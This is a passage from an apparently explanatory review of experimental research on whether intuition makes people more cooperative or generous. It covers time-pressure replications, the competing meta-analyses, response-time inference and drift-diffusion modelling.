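Despite the timer, 65.9% of students in the rushed condition missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those in the other condition failed to wait. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded the students who had not complied, as in the 2012 analysis, the rushed students appeared to give 10.37 points more than those who waited, compared with 15.31 points more in the original study.

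Results from the only Danish laboratory, in Copenhagen, show how the two analyses can disagree so much. Rushed students gave 53.5% on average, and waiting students gave 61%. But the 42 rushed students who met the deadline gave 73%, while the 65 who missed it gave only about 41%. Time pressure therefore lowered giving by 7.5 points if we count everyone, but raised it by 13 points if we count only those who obeyed.

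Across all 21 laboratories, selection could produce the whole 10-point gap if the third of students who met the deadline were already inclined to give about 16 points more than the rest. The difference in Copenhagen was twice that. The deadline may still have affected the students who met it, but selection alone could explain the gap.

The replication also tested the argument about experience on a much larger sample. Among the 2,000 students who said they had never taken part in a similar study, those who were rushed gave 2.2 points less than those who were not. This counts against the view that earlier failures were due to experienced participants, and it is the opposite of what Cone and Rand's explanation predicts. Excluding students who misunderstood the game also left almost no difference (−0.6 points). Bouwmeester and colleagues did find a gap of 12.3 points among the 792 inexperienced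 students who understood the game and obeyed the time limit. Since experience and understanding made no difference by themselves, excluding the late answers probably accounts for this gap.

FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this project and Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's experiments as failed replications. It also lists a 2018 failure by Camerer and colleagues, who repeated social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015.

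### Whether late answers could hide a real effect

In a commentary published with the replication and summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, Rand acknowledged that the null result raised "important questions" about whether time pressure causes cooperation. But he pointed out that the data fit either a true effect or selection, and he offered further analyses in favour of a true effect. His main argument was that someone who takes 15 seconds has not received the treatment and so should not be counted as rushed.

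In the replication, 34.1% of the rushed students decided within 10 seconds, as did 7.5% of those told to wait. The instructions therefore changed whether about 27% of students decided within 10 seconds. If deciding in time made each of these students give 10.4 points more, and nobody else changed, the rushed group's average would rise by about 2.8 points, but the upper limit of the confidence interval is 1.9. Late answers could thus hide an effect of up to about 7 points on the students who did speed up, but probably not one as large as the comparison of students who followed the instructions suggests.

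Even 7 points is a high limit, because many of the students who missed the deadline had hurried too. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the rushed group took roughly half as long on average as the waiting group. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, less thought means more generosity, so those late students should also have given somewhat more.

A large effect on the punctual students could coexist with no effect overall only if the deadline made the late students less generous. Bouwmeester and colleagues note that, under the social heuristics hypothesis, this would mean that being told to hurry made the late students deliberate more than students who were told to think carefully. They consider this possible in principle but know of no evidence for it. They advise researchers either to set deadlines that people can meet or to induce intuition without time pressure.

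### Designs in which people meet the deadline

If nearly everyone obeys the time limit, it hardly matters whether the analysis includes those who don't. Two groups of researchers tried to get nearly all participants to obey it.

Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior*, removed the selection bias and found that deliberation still reduced cooperation, even towards members of a competing group, where one might expect the first impulse to be hostile. They also added a control condition. Earlier experiments had compared only rushed people with people who had to wait, so they couldn't show whether haste makes people more generous or waiting makes them less so.

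The second attempt, *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018), tested 935 people in the United Kingdom, only 14% of whom reported any experience with public goods experiments. Isler and colleagues suspected that many people had missed the deadlines in earlier experiments because they were still working out how to use the slider, so they let everyone practise with it before reading about the game. Anyone who answered outside the time limit earned nothing from the game. A separate screen showed this warning for 15 seconds, which was long enough to read it but too short to plan a choice.

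It worked. In the rushed condition 90% met the deadline, and in the other 92.7% waited. Rushed choices took 6.9 seconds on average and delayed ones 32.9. Isler and colleagues gave a third of the participants the brief instructions used in 2012, and for this group the two ways of analysing the data agree, as they had not in the earlier experiments:

| Experiment | Rushed participants who missed the deadline | Effect of time pressure, everyone counted | Effect, only those who obeyed |
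|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 laboratory experiment | About half | 8.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Bouwmeester and colleagues, 21 laboratories | 66% | −0.4 points | 10.4 points |
| Isler and colleagues, brief instructions | About 10% | 7.4 points | 7.1 points |

Isler and colleagues present their result as the first evidence for intuitive cooperation under time pressure from researchers unconnected with Rand's group. It is good evidence that the effect need not come from selection, but not strong evidence of its size. The difference in contributions was significant in a rank-based test (p = 0.025), but the 95% interval for the difference in average contributions, from −0.2 to 15.1 points, just includes zero.

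The other two thirds of the participants read longer explanations. One version set out the payoffs in formulas and worked examples, as experimental economists prefer, and ran to 730 words instead of 202. Isler and colleagues expected it to make everyone reflective and so remove the effect, and rushed participants indeed gave only 0.5 points less. The other version let participants try out contributions on an on-screen calculator. In that version, rushed participants gave 4.8 points more, which could easily be chance.

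Isler and colleagues then combined the brief and calculator versions, the two in which they had expected an effect, and found a significant difference of 6.1 points. Combining all three versions gives a difference of about 3.9 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 8. The contrast between the brief and the long instructions could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that formulas suppress a generous impulse. An effect of about 4 points in every version would also fit the data.

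An effect of that size would also fit the replication in 21 laboratories, where late answers could have hidden an effect of up to 7 points, and it lies inside the interval for Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's eight comparisons. The experimental results therefore contradict each other less than the papers' conclusions do. They are fairly strong evidence against the gap of 10 to 15 points that appears when most of the people who answer slowly are missing from one group.

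Another doubt about time-pressure experiments is that rushed participants may give by mistake, because they haven't noticed that they would earn more by keeping the money, while those who have to wait can use the time to grasp the rules. Time pressure would then appear to make people generous when it only leaves them confused. Earlier researchers had checked understanding with untimed questions, which might have given rushed participants time to catch up. Isler and colleagues put time limits on these questions too, and assigned the limits at random. Rushed participants understood the game about as often as the others, whichever instructions they had read.

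Only 43% of people given the brief instructions could say both which contribution would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most. The long instructions lowered this to 32%, and the calculator raised it to 51%. With the brief instructions, the effect of time pressure was significant only among people who understood the game. Bear and Rand's model would lead us to expect this, because people who don't realise that giving loses them money have no reason to stop giving after thinking about it. But the estimates for the two groups are too imprecise to establish that the effect differed between them.

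These results haven't settled whether people's first impulse is generous or selfish, even for Isler, whose 2021 paper with Gächter and other colleagues refers to "selfish intuitions" in its title. A generous first impulse also doesn't explain most of the giving, because participants in the 2018 experiment who had to think for at least ten seconds still contributed more than half of their money. Isler and colleagues suggest that these participants may genuinely prefer to cooperate, or may have a habit of cooperating that persists even when they reflect.

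## What the meta-analyses find

Most experiments on intuition and cooperation are too small to distinguish an effect of 4 percentage points from no effect. Researchers have therefore used meta-analyses to average the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The effect in each experiment is the share of their money that people gave when pushed towards intuition, minus the share they gave when pushed towards deliberation. The published averages range from 1.0 to 8.2 percentage points, although the analysts drew largely on the same experiments. They disagreed about which participants, instructions and games to count.

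### Rand's 2016 estimate

*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* combines 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Of these studies, 51 measured pure cooperation, using one-shot prisoner's dilemmas or public goods games, or the second player's decision in a trust game. In a trust game, the first player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. The other 16 studies measured strategic cooperation, such as sending money in a trust game, which benefits the sender if the second player returns enough.

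The experimenters promoted intuition in several ways besides deadlines. Some made participants remember a string of digits while they chose (cognitive load), or tired them beforehand with a demanding task (ego depletion). Others used an induction, such as the 2012 writing task or an instruction to trust one's intuition.

Promoting intuition raised pure cooperation by 17.3% in relative terms. *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (2024), Capraro's review of the same literature, gives the absolute difference as 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 3.4 to 8.9). Strategic cooperation hardly changed, with an estimated difference of −0.4 points (interval −3.0 to 2.1). The social heuristics hypothesis predicts this contrast. If haste or distraction simply made people careless with money, they should have given more in both kinds of game.

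The main analysis excluded participants who had not complied with the manipulation, which risks the selection problem that affected the time-pressure experiments. In *Social dilemma cooperation (unlike Dictator Game giving) is intuitive*, Rand later reported results with and without these participants for the 31 experiments whose raw data he had. Excluding them raised the estimated effect from 5.9 to 8.2 points. Across all 51 experiments, excluding them raised the estimate from about 4.2 points, in an intent-to-treat analysis, to 6.1.

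### More experiments and a smaller effect

In *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (2020), Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues analysed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. They kept 44 of Rand's 51 experiments and added newer ones, including the 21 laboratories of the registered replication. They counted all participants, including those who had not complied, and restricted the main analysis to one-shot games in which all players choose at the same time. They also included experiments that mentioned the deadline in the instructions, which Rand had excluded because participants worrying about a deadline while reading the rules may not take them in.

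Intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 points on average, an effect very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.005). But the effects in individual experiments ranged from −9 to 32 points. Kvarven and colleagues attribute 62% of this variation to real differences between the experiments and the rest to sampling error. They estimate that the true effect varies across experiments with a standard deviation of about 5 points. A true effect of −8 in one experiment would therefore not be very surprising, and the average of 2.19 is of little use for predicting the result of any particular experiment.

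To find the source of the variation, they estimated the effect separately for each way of promoting intuition:

| How the experimenters promoted intuition | Estimated effect on cooperation, in points |
|---|---|
| Ego depletion | 0.4 |
| Time pressure | 0.6 |
| Cognitive load | 1.3 |
| Recalling a time when intuition worked | 1.8 |
| Other inductions, such as instructions in a foreign language | 3.2 |
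| Telling people to follow emotion over reason | 15.5 |

Only the emotion instruction, used in six of the 82 experiments, differed significantly from time pressure. When Kvarven and colleagues removed those six, the average effect fell to 1 point, an effect that could be due to chance (p = 0.076), and the share of variation due to real differences between experiments fell from 62% to 20%.

Kvarven and colleagues conclude that the overall effect depends exclusively on these six experiments. Its statistical significance does, but its size depends on them only partly. The six experiments have an effect of about 15 points and make up 7% of the data, so they contribute about 1 point to the overall average. The other 76 experiments contribute nearly as much.

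Kvarven and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need at least 50,176 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 point. That is about 14 times as many as took part in the 21-laboratory replication. A typical experiment can reach significance only if it greatly overestimates an effect this small.

Publication bias in the early literature may explain some of the decline since 2016. Rand ran three standard tests for such bias and found no sign of it. However, when Kvarven and colleagues analysed only preregistered experiments, whose results are harder to select after the fact, the effect was 0.79 points and not significant.

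### Why an emotion instruction may suggest the answer

In the six experiments, researchers asked some participants to rely on emotion when they chose and others to rely on reason. Participants often try to do what they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Kvarven and colleagues think that people told to use their heart may take this as encouragement to be nice, and that people told to use their brain may take it as advice to work out what they stand to lose. Participants can infer much less from a deadline. With ten seconds to choose, they may guess that the study is about speed, but not whether the researchers expect fast people to be generous or selfish.

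Instructing people to consult their feelings may also fail to isolate intuition, even if nobody is trying to please the experimenter. A person can think for a long time about how disappointed the others would be if she kept her money. The experiments may therefore show that emotion favours giving without showing that quick, effortless thinking does.

Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, accepts that emotion instructions have a larger effect than other manipulations, but argues that the hypothesis doesn't depend on them. He combined 91 experiments, this time including all participants, and found an effect of 3.1 points. Without the experiments that used emotion instructions, the effect was 1.6 points and still significant (p = 0.009).

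The emotion instruction may also have had the largest effect because it was the only manipulation strong enough to change how people decide. Capraro points out that participants facing a deadline can usually read the instructions for as long as they like, so they may have made up their minds before the clock starts. Some meta-analyses also suggest that ego depletion does not exist once publication bias is taken into account. If most manipulations barely affect how people think, an average effect near zero is weak evidence against the hypothesis. But it does not support the hypothesis either, and the hypothesis gave no reason in advance to expect an emotion instruction to work where the others failed.

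Researchers could separate these explanations by using the same instruction in games of strategic cooperation. A wish to seem nice should raise giving there too, while the social heuristics hypothesis predicts little change.

### What separates the estimates

All four analyses of cooperation covered deadlines, cognitive load, ego depletion and inductions. Their estimates, in percentage points, are:

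| Analysis | Experiments on pure cooperation | Without non-compliers | Everyone counted | Everyone counted, no emotion instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* | 51, including second players in trust games | 6.1 | 4.2 | – |
| Rand, 2017 | 31 of the same 51 | 8.2 | 5.9 | – |
| Kvarven and colleagues | 82, only one-shot games with simultaneous choices | – | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Rand, 2019 | 91, with a wider range of games | – | 3.1 | 1.6 |

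Including participants who did not comply with their assigned condition lowers the estimate by about 2 points, and excluding experiments that used emotion instructions lowers it by a further 1 to 1.5. Newer experiments also reduced the intent-to-treat estimate, which fell from 4.2 points in 2016 to between 2 and 3 by 2020. Rand and his critics argued most about which games to include, but that choice changes the estimate by less than 1 point.

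Rand holds that second players in trust games face the same problem as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because keeping the money always leaves them better off. He argues that Kvarven and colleagues found no effect because they left such games out. They reply that they tried adding the sequential games in several combinations. Without the emotion instructions, the effect never exceeded 1.8 points and was never significant.

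Kvarven and colleagues left out two field experiments in which people decided, under different time constraints, whether to return a lost glove. Rand counts these as pure cooperation. Kvarven and colleagues excluded them because no money was at stake and, according to Capraro, because they regarded returning the glove as altruism, since its owner could not return the favour. The 82 experiments, the seven of Rand's that Kvarven and colleagues had dropped, and these two add up to Rand's total of 91. If Rand reached his total this way, the disagreement about statistical significance may largely depend on whether the two glove experiments are included.

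The disagreement is small. Without the emotion instructions, Rand's confidence interval is 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points, and the p-value that Kvarven and colleagues report implies an interval of about −0.1 to 2.1. In a public goods game where each player holds 40 cents, Rand's estimate of 1.6 points amounts to less than a cent.

The smaller estimates also weaken the contrast between pure and strategic cooperation. In 2016 the two effects were 6.5 points apart, and their intervals did not overlap. If the effect on pure cooperation is 1.6 points, the gap from the 2016 estimate for strategic cooperation shrinks to 2 points. The strategic studies had only 2,220 participants, so chance could easily produce a gap that small. Unless the results from emotion instructions count as evidence, the data no longer show that intuition affects the two kinds of cooperation differently.

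Rand recommends designs in which more participants comply with the manipulation and understand the game, and expects these designs to produce larger effects. Kvarven and colleagues doubt that higher compliance would make much difference. In existing experiments, they found no clear relationship between compliance and effect size, either overall or among time-pressure studies. This comparison is only suggestive, because experiments with high compliance also differ from the rest in other ways.

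### Whether the average hides opposite effects

An average near zero could mean that promoting intuition does nothing, or that it makes some people more generous and others less. Capraro lists the experiments on one-shot dilemmas by manipulation and outcome. Among the entries for time limits, six found that time pressure raised cooperation, seven found no effect and four found that it lowered cooperation. Another eight found that the direction or size of the effect depended on the participants or the game. Inductions had more positive results, with five entries finding that intuition raised cooperation and two finding no effect, though two of those five used emotion instructions. Three entries found that ego depletion had no effect, one found that it lowered cooperation, and none found that it raised cooperation. This tally ignores each study's precision and counts the 21-laboratory replication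 as a single entry.

Time pressure may make people do more of what they were already inclined to do, which could explain some of the mixed results. In an experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani that Capraro describes, time pressure raised cooperation among people who generally care about others' earnings, lowered it among competitive people, and did not change it among individualists, who care mainly about their own earnings. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis of response times with 5,232 participants, reports that highly prosocial people cooperate quickly, highly individualist people defect quickly, and people with weaker preferences take longer.

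Kvarven and colleagues found little variation between experiments after removing the emotion instructions, but prosocial and competitive people could still respond in opposite ways. If every sample contains a similar mixture of the two, the opposite effects will cancel to the same extent in each experiment, and the results will be similar. However, studies that look for such differences between people usually test several of them, which makes false positives more likely.

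Capraro also counts eleven experiments published since 2020. Five found that intuition raised cooperation, two found that it lowered cooperation, and four found no effect. In the two experiments where intuition lowered cooperation, the slower group had to give reasons for their choice. Besides making people think, this may lead them to give some of the money away to avoid looking selfish. Capraro concludes that promoting intuition has either no effect on cooperation or a small positive one that varies widely.

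### Intuition as self-preservation

Besides cooperation, Capraro's review covers altruism, honesty, rewarding and punishing others, and moral dilemmas in which a person can break a rule for the greater good. From these results, Capraro proposes that intuition serves self-preservation. On this account, people intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when that could bring harm to themselves), and dislike having less than others.

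Like the social heuristics hypothesis, the proposal treats intuitions as rules that people have internalised, but it differs on what the rules are for. None of its three rules is a general habit of cooperating. A dislike of having less than others could even discourage cooperation with strangers, since a player who gives while the rest keep their money ends up with the least. But someone who sees keeping the money as harming the group would have an intuitive reason to give. Rules for self-preservation could therefore favour either giving or keeping the money in a public goods game, which would fit a small and variable average effect but makes the proposal hard to test with such games.

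### Giving in the dictator game

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with someone who has no say. Unlike a contribution in a public goods game, a gift adds nothing to the total. Repetition therefore can't make giving worthwhile by itself, because two people who take turns handing each other a dollar end up where they started. A narrow reading of the social heuristics hypothesis predicts no intuitive giving in this game. In *Social Heuristics and Social Roles*, Rand, Brescoll and colleagues considered a broader reading, in which giving becomes a habit if it protects a person's reputation. They argued that this applies mainly to women, because others expect women to be unselfish and penalise those who are not, for example in hiring and promotion.

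To test this, they combined 22 experiments with 4,366 participants, including those who had broken the time limits. Thirteen were their own previously unpublished experiments, and they included even failed pilots to avoid selecting favourable results. Promoting intuition raised women's giving by 3.8 percentage points and lowered men's by 2.0 points, though the effect on men was not quite significant.

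Rand and colleagues then examined 1,831 participants who had also described their own personalities. Deliberation lowered giving by 7.8 points among women who described themselves in traditionally masculine terms, such as dominant or independent. It made no difference among women who chose more traditionally feminine terms, or among men. They took this as support for their explanation, since women who reject the expected role should drop the habit of giving once they think about it. But these participants came from three of the same 22 experiments, so the result isn't independent evidence that women give intuitively.

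Men and women can both gain from cooperating repeatedly, so the hypothesis predicts no such gap in social dilemmas. Rand found no clear gap in the 31 experiments for which he had raw data. When he left out non-compliers, intuition raised cooperation by 9.0 points among women and 6.2 among men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A later meta-analysis did not find the gender difference in the dictator game. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 60 experiments with a total of 12,574 participants. In some of the experiments, people donated to a charity. Promoting intuition changed giving by an average of −0.015 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.070 to 0.041. One standard deviation is about 25 percentage points in the data of Rand and colleagues, so the average effect is less than half a percentage point. None of the four types of manipulation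 had a significant effect. Of the 13 individual experiments that did find a significant effect, eight found that intuition made people more selfish and five found that it made them more generous.

Fromell and colleagues could separate men from women in 50 experiments. They also analysed the earlier experiments, apart from four that had deceived participants, separately from the 32 they had added. The effects of promoting intuition, in standard deviations, were:

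| Experiments | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the 2016 analysis, without deception | 0.135 | −0.078 |
| The 32 added experiments | −0.070 | −0.066 |
| All 50 | −0.008 | −0.079 |

The effect among women still appears when only the earlier experiments are analyzed, so adding the new ones must have removed it. Across all the experiments, intuition made men slightly but significantly more selfish, but the difference between men and women was not significant. Fromell and colleagues warn that their result for men could be a false positive, just like the earlier result for women.

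Researchers also tested whether other conditions, such as the size of the stakes, the country and the type of participant, might determine the direction of the effect. The only one that seemed as if it might matter was whether people gave away their own money or took money already allocated to the other person. Intuition may favour leaving money where it is, which would make people look more generous when they are deciding whether to take it. Only eight experiments used the taking version, and the result was significant in just one of three analyses.

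Because the effect might still differ from person to person in ways nobody had measured, Fromell and colleagues designed an experiment that would work whether people's impulse was selfish or generous. Dictators made 16 choices. For half of the dictators, the option that earned them more always left the other person with less, while for the rest it was better for both. If intuition and deliberation disagree about generosity, the first group should have used up willpower in settling the conflict. All the dictators then spent five minutes naming the colour of words that spelled out a different colour, which required them to suppress the urge to read the words.

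Fromell and colleagues found no evidence that the conflict had depleted anyone's willpower. They treat this as evidence against dual-process accounts of altruism, but their test is valid only if using willpower depletes it. The ego-depletion experiments depend on the same doubtful assumption.

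## What response times and first answers reveal

Researchers can also record how long people take to decide when nobody hurries them. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) timed 212 people playing a four-person public goods game and found that those who decided faster gave more. This suggested to them that intuition favours cooperation, and they designed their deadline and writing experiments to test the idea.

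Intuitive decisions are usually fast, but speed alone doesn't show that a decision was intuitive. People also decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option, and slowly when they are torn.

### Quick choices and easy choices

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, give the example of an experimenter who wants to know whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. If she offers good ales and poor bourbons, most people will quickly choose ale. If a colleague offers good bourbons and poor ales, most will quickly choose bourbon. These quick choices reflect the quality of the drinks on offer, so neither experiment shows which type people intuitively prefer.

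Krajbich and colleagues showed how easily such an effect appears with data from 41 people who had repeatedly chosen between $25 now and a larger sum later. The full set of 216 choices was well balanced, and people took about as long to choose either option. The researchers then kept only the 140 choices in which the immediate money was fairly attractive. In this subset, people took 1.15 seconds to choose the immediate money and 1.26 seconds to choose to wait, a significant difference. A researcher who saw only these choices might have concluded that impatience is intuitive.

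In a dictator game, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a more generous split. They took about 2.8 seconds to choose the selfish split and 3.1 seconds to choose the generous one. But the generous split often cost them a lot of money, and they chose the selfish one 64% of the time. Krajbich and colleagues estimated how strongly each person preferred one split to the other, and found that selfish and generous choices took equally long when the preferences were equally strong.

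They also repeated the 2012 public goods game with 175 students in Zurich. Each student played three versions, in which every unit contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units to each group member. The original game used 0.5.

| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

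The faster half gave more than the slower half only when giving was cheap. In the original version they gave less, although that difference could be due to chance. If fast decisions revealed a generous intuition, the faster half should have given more in every version. Their giving also varied more with the payoffs, from 14% to 70%, compared with 38% to 58% for the slower half. Intuition is supposed to respond little to the details of the situation, so these fast decisions do not look intuitive.

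Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) reached a similar conclusion about response times in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*. They found that people who gave everything and people who gave nothing both decided quickly, while those who gave something in between took longer. Whether fast people look generous therefore depends on how many people are at each extreme. Suppose 60 people quickly give everything, 20 quickly give nothing, and 20 give half after some hesitation. The fast people give 75% on average and the slow ones 50%. If instead 20 people give everything and 60 give nothing, the fast people give 25% on average and the slow ones still give 50%.

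Evans and colleagues then tested the effects of conflict and deliberation separately. Making participants feel more conflicted led them to take longer and choose more intermediate amounts. Encouraging participants to rely on intuition increased cooperation, but it didn't change how conflicted they felt or make their choices more extreme. Evans and Rand have since written that it is generally incorrect to infer intuition from how quickly people decide at their own pace. They still regard deadline experiments as evidence about intuition, because the experimenter changes how long people take.

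Measuring conflict more directly doesn't show which impulse came first either. Kieslich and Hilbig tracked people's mouse movements during social dilemmas and found more conflict in defectors than in cooperators, which they took to mean that cooperation is the default. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2015), in *Less cognitive conflict does not imply choice of the default option*, object that conflict can also come from successfully resisting an impulse. A defector who wavers may have overcome an urge to help, or tried and failed to overcome an urge to keep the money.

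### Who cooperates quickly, and where

If people decide faster when they have a clear preference, some should cooperate quickly and others slowly. The meta-analysis *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* found this pattern among prosocial and individualist people, and traced part of it to how extreme their choices were. In *Cognitive processes underlying distributional preferences*, Chen and Fischbacher (2019) first estimated what each participant cared about, then timed the same people in new games. People took longer when more of the motives that mattered to them conflicted, and decided faster when one option was clearly better for them. But Chen and Fischbacher also found that selfishness was more intuitive for more selfish people, so they do not think strength of preference explains everything.

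The link between speed and cooperation also depends on the setting. Across four studies of repeated games, *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* reports that cooperation was faster than defection in the first round, when players did not yet know how others behaved. In later rounds, players were faster to cooperate among cooperative neighbours and faster to defect among uncooperative ones. Evans and Rand cite a comparison in which Americans were quicker to cooperate and Indians quicker to defect. Isler and colleagues found that fast decisions were more generous when the task was described as putting tokens into a pool rather than taking them out.

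Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, tested whether people who decide slowly are less settled in their choice, using 13,560 decisions by 1,462 people in a ten-round network game. A defector who took about 2.7 times as long as another had 44% higher odds of cooperating in the next round, while a cooperator who took that much longer had 24% lower odds of cooperating again. We would expect this if slow deciders were close to indifferent, because a small change in circumstances could then change their choice. If slow defectors had instead reasoned their way out of a generous impulse, they would have no obvious reason to return to cooperation more often than fast defectors.

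### The drift-diffusion model

Average response times combine the effects of a person's initial leaning, strength of preference and caution. Researchers try to separate these with the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to study memory and perception. It treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence for one of two options.

Imagine a marker on a line between 0 and a. If it reaches 0 the person defects, and if it reaches a she cooperates. In each short interval dt, the marker moves by

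dx = v dt + random noise.

The starting point is za, where z is between 0 and 1. A value of z above one half means that the person leans towards cooperation before weighing any evidence. The drift rate v gives the direction and speed of her movement towards a decision as she weighs the evidence, and is negative if the evidence favours defection. The distance a between the boundaries represents caution, since she needs more evidence to decide when they are farther apart. Researchers usually add a fixed time for seeing the screen and pressing the button.

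The probability of cooperating is z when there is no drift, and 1/(1 + e^(−av)) when the starting point is neutral. A biased starting point and drift can therefore produce the same share of cooperative choices, but they affect decision times differently. The table uses a = 5 and a noise variance of 1 per second, and excludes the time needed to see the choice and press a key.

| Case | Share who cooperate | Average time to cooperate | Average time to defect |
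|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning only (z = 0.6, v = 0) | 60% | 5.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Drift only (z = 0.5, v = 0.08) | 60% | 6.2 s | 6.2 s |
| No leaning, half the people with v = 0.4 and half with v = −0.1 | 63% | 5.2 s | 5.9 s |

A leaning towards cooperation shortens the path to that boundary, so cooperative choices are faster. Drift towards cooperation from a neutral start makes cooperation more common but not faster than defection, so researchers can estimate z and v separately. The last row pools people with different drifts. Nobody in that group has an initial leaning, but cooperation is still faster because the people with the strongest preferences happen to be cooperators. Researchers who assumed that everyone had the same drift would mistake this for a leaning.

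The model can also reproduce the main prediction of the social heuristics hypothesis. Suppose people lean towards cooperation (z = 0.6) but the evidence favours defection (v = −0.2). With a = 5, they cooperate 36% of the time. If a deadline makes them less cautious, so that a falls to 2, they cooperate 50% of the time, because the marker has less time to drift from its starting point. Krajbich and colleagues point out that such a response bias doesn't imply two separate processes, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on there being two.

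### Fitting the model to repeated games

*A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (Gallotti and Grujić, 2019) applied the model to two repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one, 169 students in Madrid played 165 rounds, each with eight neighbours at a time. Their neighbours stayed the same in the first and last phases and changed every round in the middle phase. In the other, a small group in Brussels played 100 rounds in fixed pairs.

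Both experiments began with about 60% cooperation and decisions that took around 7 seconds. The estimated drift was close to zero, which makes sense because players had not yet seen what anyone else would do. The estimated starting point leaned towards cooperation, with z between 0.55 and 0.6. Cooperation then became almost universal in the pairs but fell to about 20% on the network. The drift moved towards cooperation in the pairs and towards defection on the network, and soon explained most choices. On the network, the starting point altered at most about 10% of decisions.

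The starting point also moved, though less, towards what the other players were doing. On the network it shifted towards defection during each phase, but returned to its original value after each pause. Gallotti and Grujić see this as a resilient intuitive optimism about other people.

They equate the starting point with intuition and the drift with deliberation, but the model doesn't require either. Before timing began, the Madrid students had read the instructions and worked out the earnings in four examples, so some of their initial leaning may have come from deliberation. Gallotti and Grujić also estimated one drift rate for many players at a time, which risks the error in the last row of the table. Drift rates do seem to differ between people. *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma experiments* (2022), which applies the model to three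 experiments, links fast deliberation to behaviour that does not depend on what others do.

The first-round leaning was not towards pure cooperation either. A player lost nothing by cooperating with a defector, because she earned nothing either way. In the pairs and in two of the three network phases, players also kept the same partners. Someone who had thought carefully about these games might well have begun by cooperating.

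### Asking for two answers

Asking people for an answer before and after they deliberate shows more directly what deliberation changes. *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) reports seven studies that used this two-response method. In the first, 112 Hungarian students divided 100 points between themselves and a stranger. A typical choice was between keeping 61 points and keeping 51.

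Before each choice, the students saw a three-by-three grid with four crosses and had to remember where the crosses were. They then had four seconds to give the first answer that came to mind. Bago and colleagues chose this limit because people in a pretest needed 3.4 seconds on average just to read the options and click on one at random. After the first answer and the memory test, the students saw the same choice again and could take as long as they liked. Bago and colleagues dropped the 9.6% of trials in which a student missed the deadline or failed the memory test.

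| First answer | Final answer | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 42.8% |
| Generous | Generous | 39.6% |
| Selfish | Generous | 8.8% |
| Generous | Selfish | 7.6% |

Only 15% of the final selfish choices had started out as generous, whereas most should have if selfishness came mainly from deliberation. There is similar evidence against the self-control account, since only 18% of the final generous choices had started out as selfish. Changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Bago and colleagues report that people also mostly kept their first answers in the team's other studies, which included public goods games and a game in which people could punish unfair offers. They conclude that selfish and generous people mostly have different intuitions.

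Only 16% of first answers differed from the final answers. About half would have differed if the first answers had been guesses, so most of them probably were not. A more serious worry is that people stick to their first answer to look consistent. Bago and colleagues checked this by asking 82 other students for a single answer with no time limit. These students were selfish in 43.4% of choices, compared with 50.4% of final answers in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. But a wish to be consistent would suppress changes in both directions and could leave the average unchanged, so this check would probably miss it.

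It is also unclear how much anyone deliberated the second time. The students who gave a single answer took only about 2.5 seconds, although they had no time limit. The choice was simple, and each student faced 16 similar ones. The result is good evidence that people rarely correct themselves when they can reflect as much as they like, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they thought hard.

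The social heuristics hypothesis is mainly about cooperation, not giving in dictator games, so the similar findings in public goods games are stronger evidence against it. In Bear and Rand's model, dual-process cooperators defect only after deliberating, but most of the selfish people in these studies seem to have been selfish from the start.

### Fast mistakes

Fast players may also give by mistake. In the usual public goods game, the selfish choice is to give nothing, so any mistake by a selfish player is a contribution and looks like generosity.

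*Error-Prone Inference from Response Time* (Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund, 2018) uses games designed to make mistakes recognisable. Each player in a group of four had $10. A player earned the most by contributing $3 in the "Low" version and $7 in the "High" version. In both versions, the group earned the most if everyone gave $9. Anyone who gave less than $3 in the Low version, or less than $7 in the High version, reduced both her own earnings and everyone else's, which neither a selfish nor a generous person has a reason to do.

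Fast players gave more than slow ones in the Low version, as in the 2012 data, but less in the High version. Each extra minute of thought was associated with a contribution $1.14 lower in the Low version and $0.96 higher in the High version. Fast players gave about the same amount in both, as they would if many of them didn't understand the payoffs. Someone who picks a number at random from 0 to 10 gives $5 on average, which looks generous when the selfish choice is $3 and stingy when it is $7. Fast players also made more outright mistakes. Recalde and colleagues found the same patterns when they imposed deadlines and delays, and in a simpler game where giving everything was best for both the player and the group.

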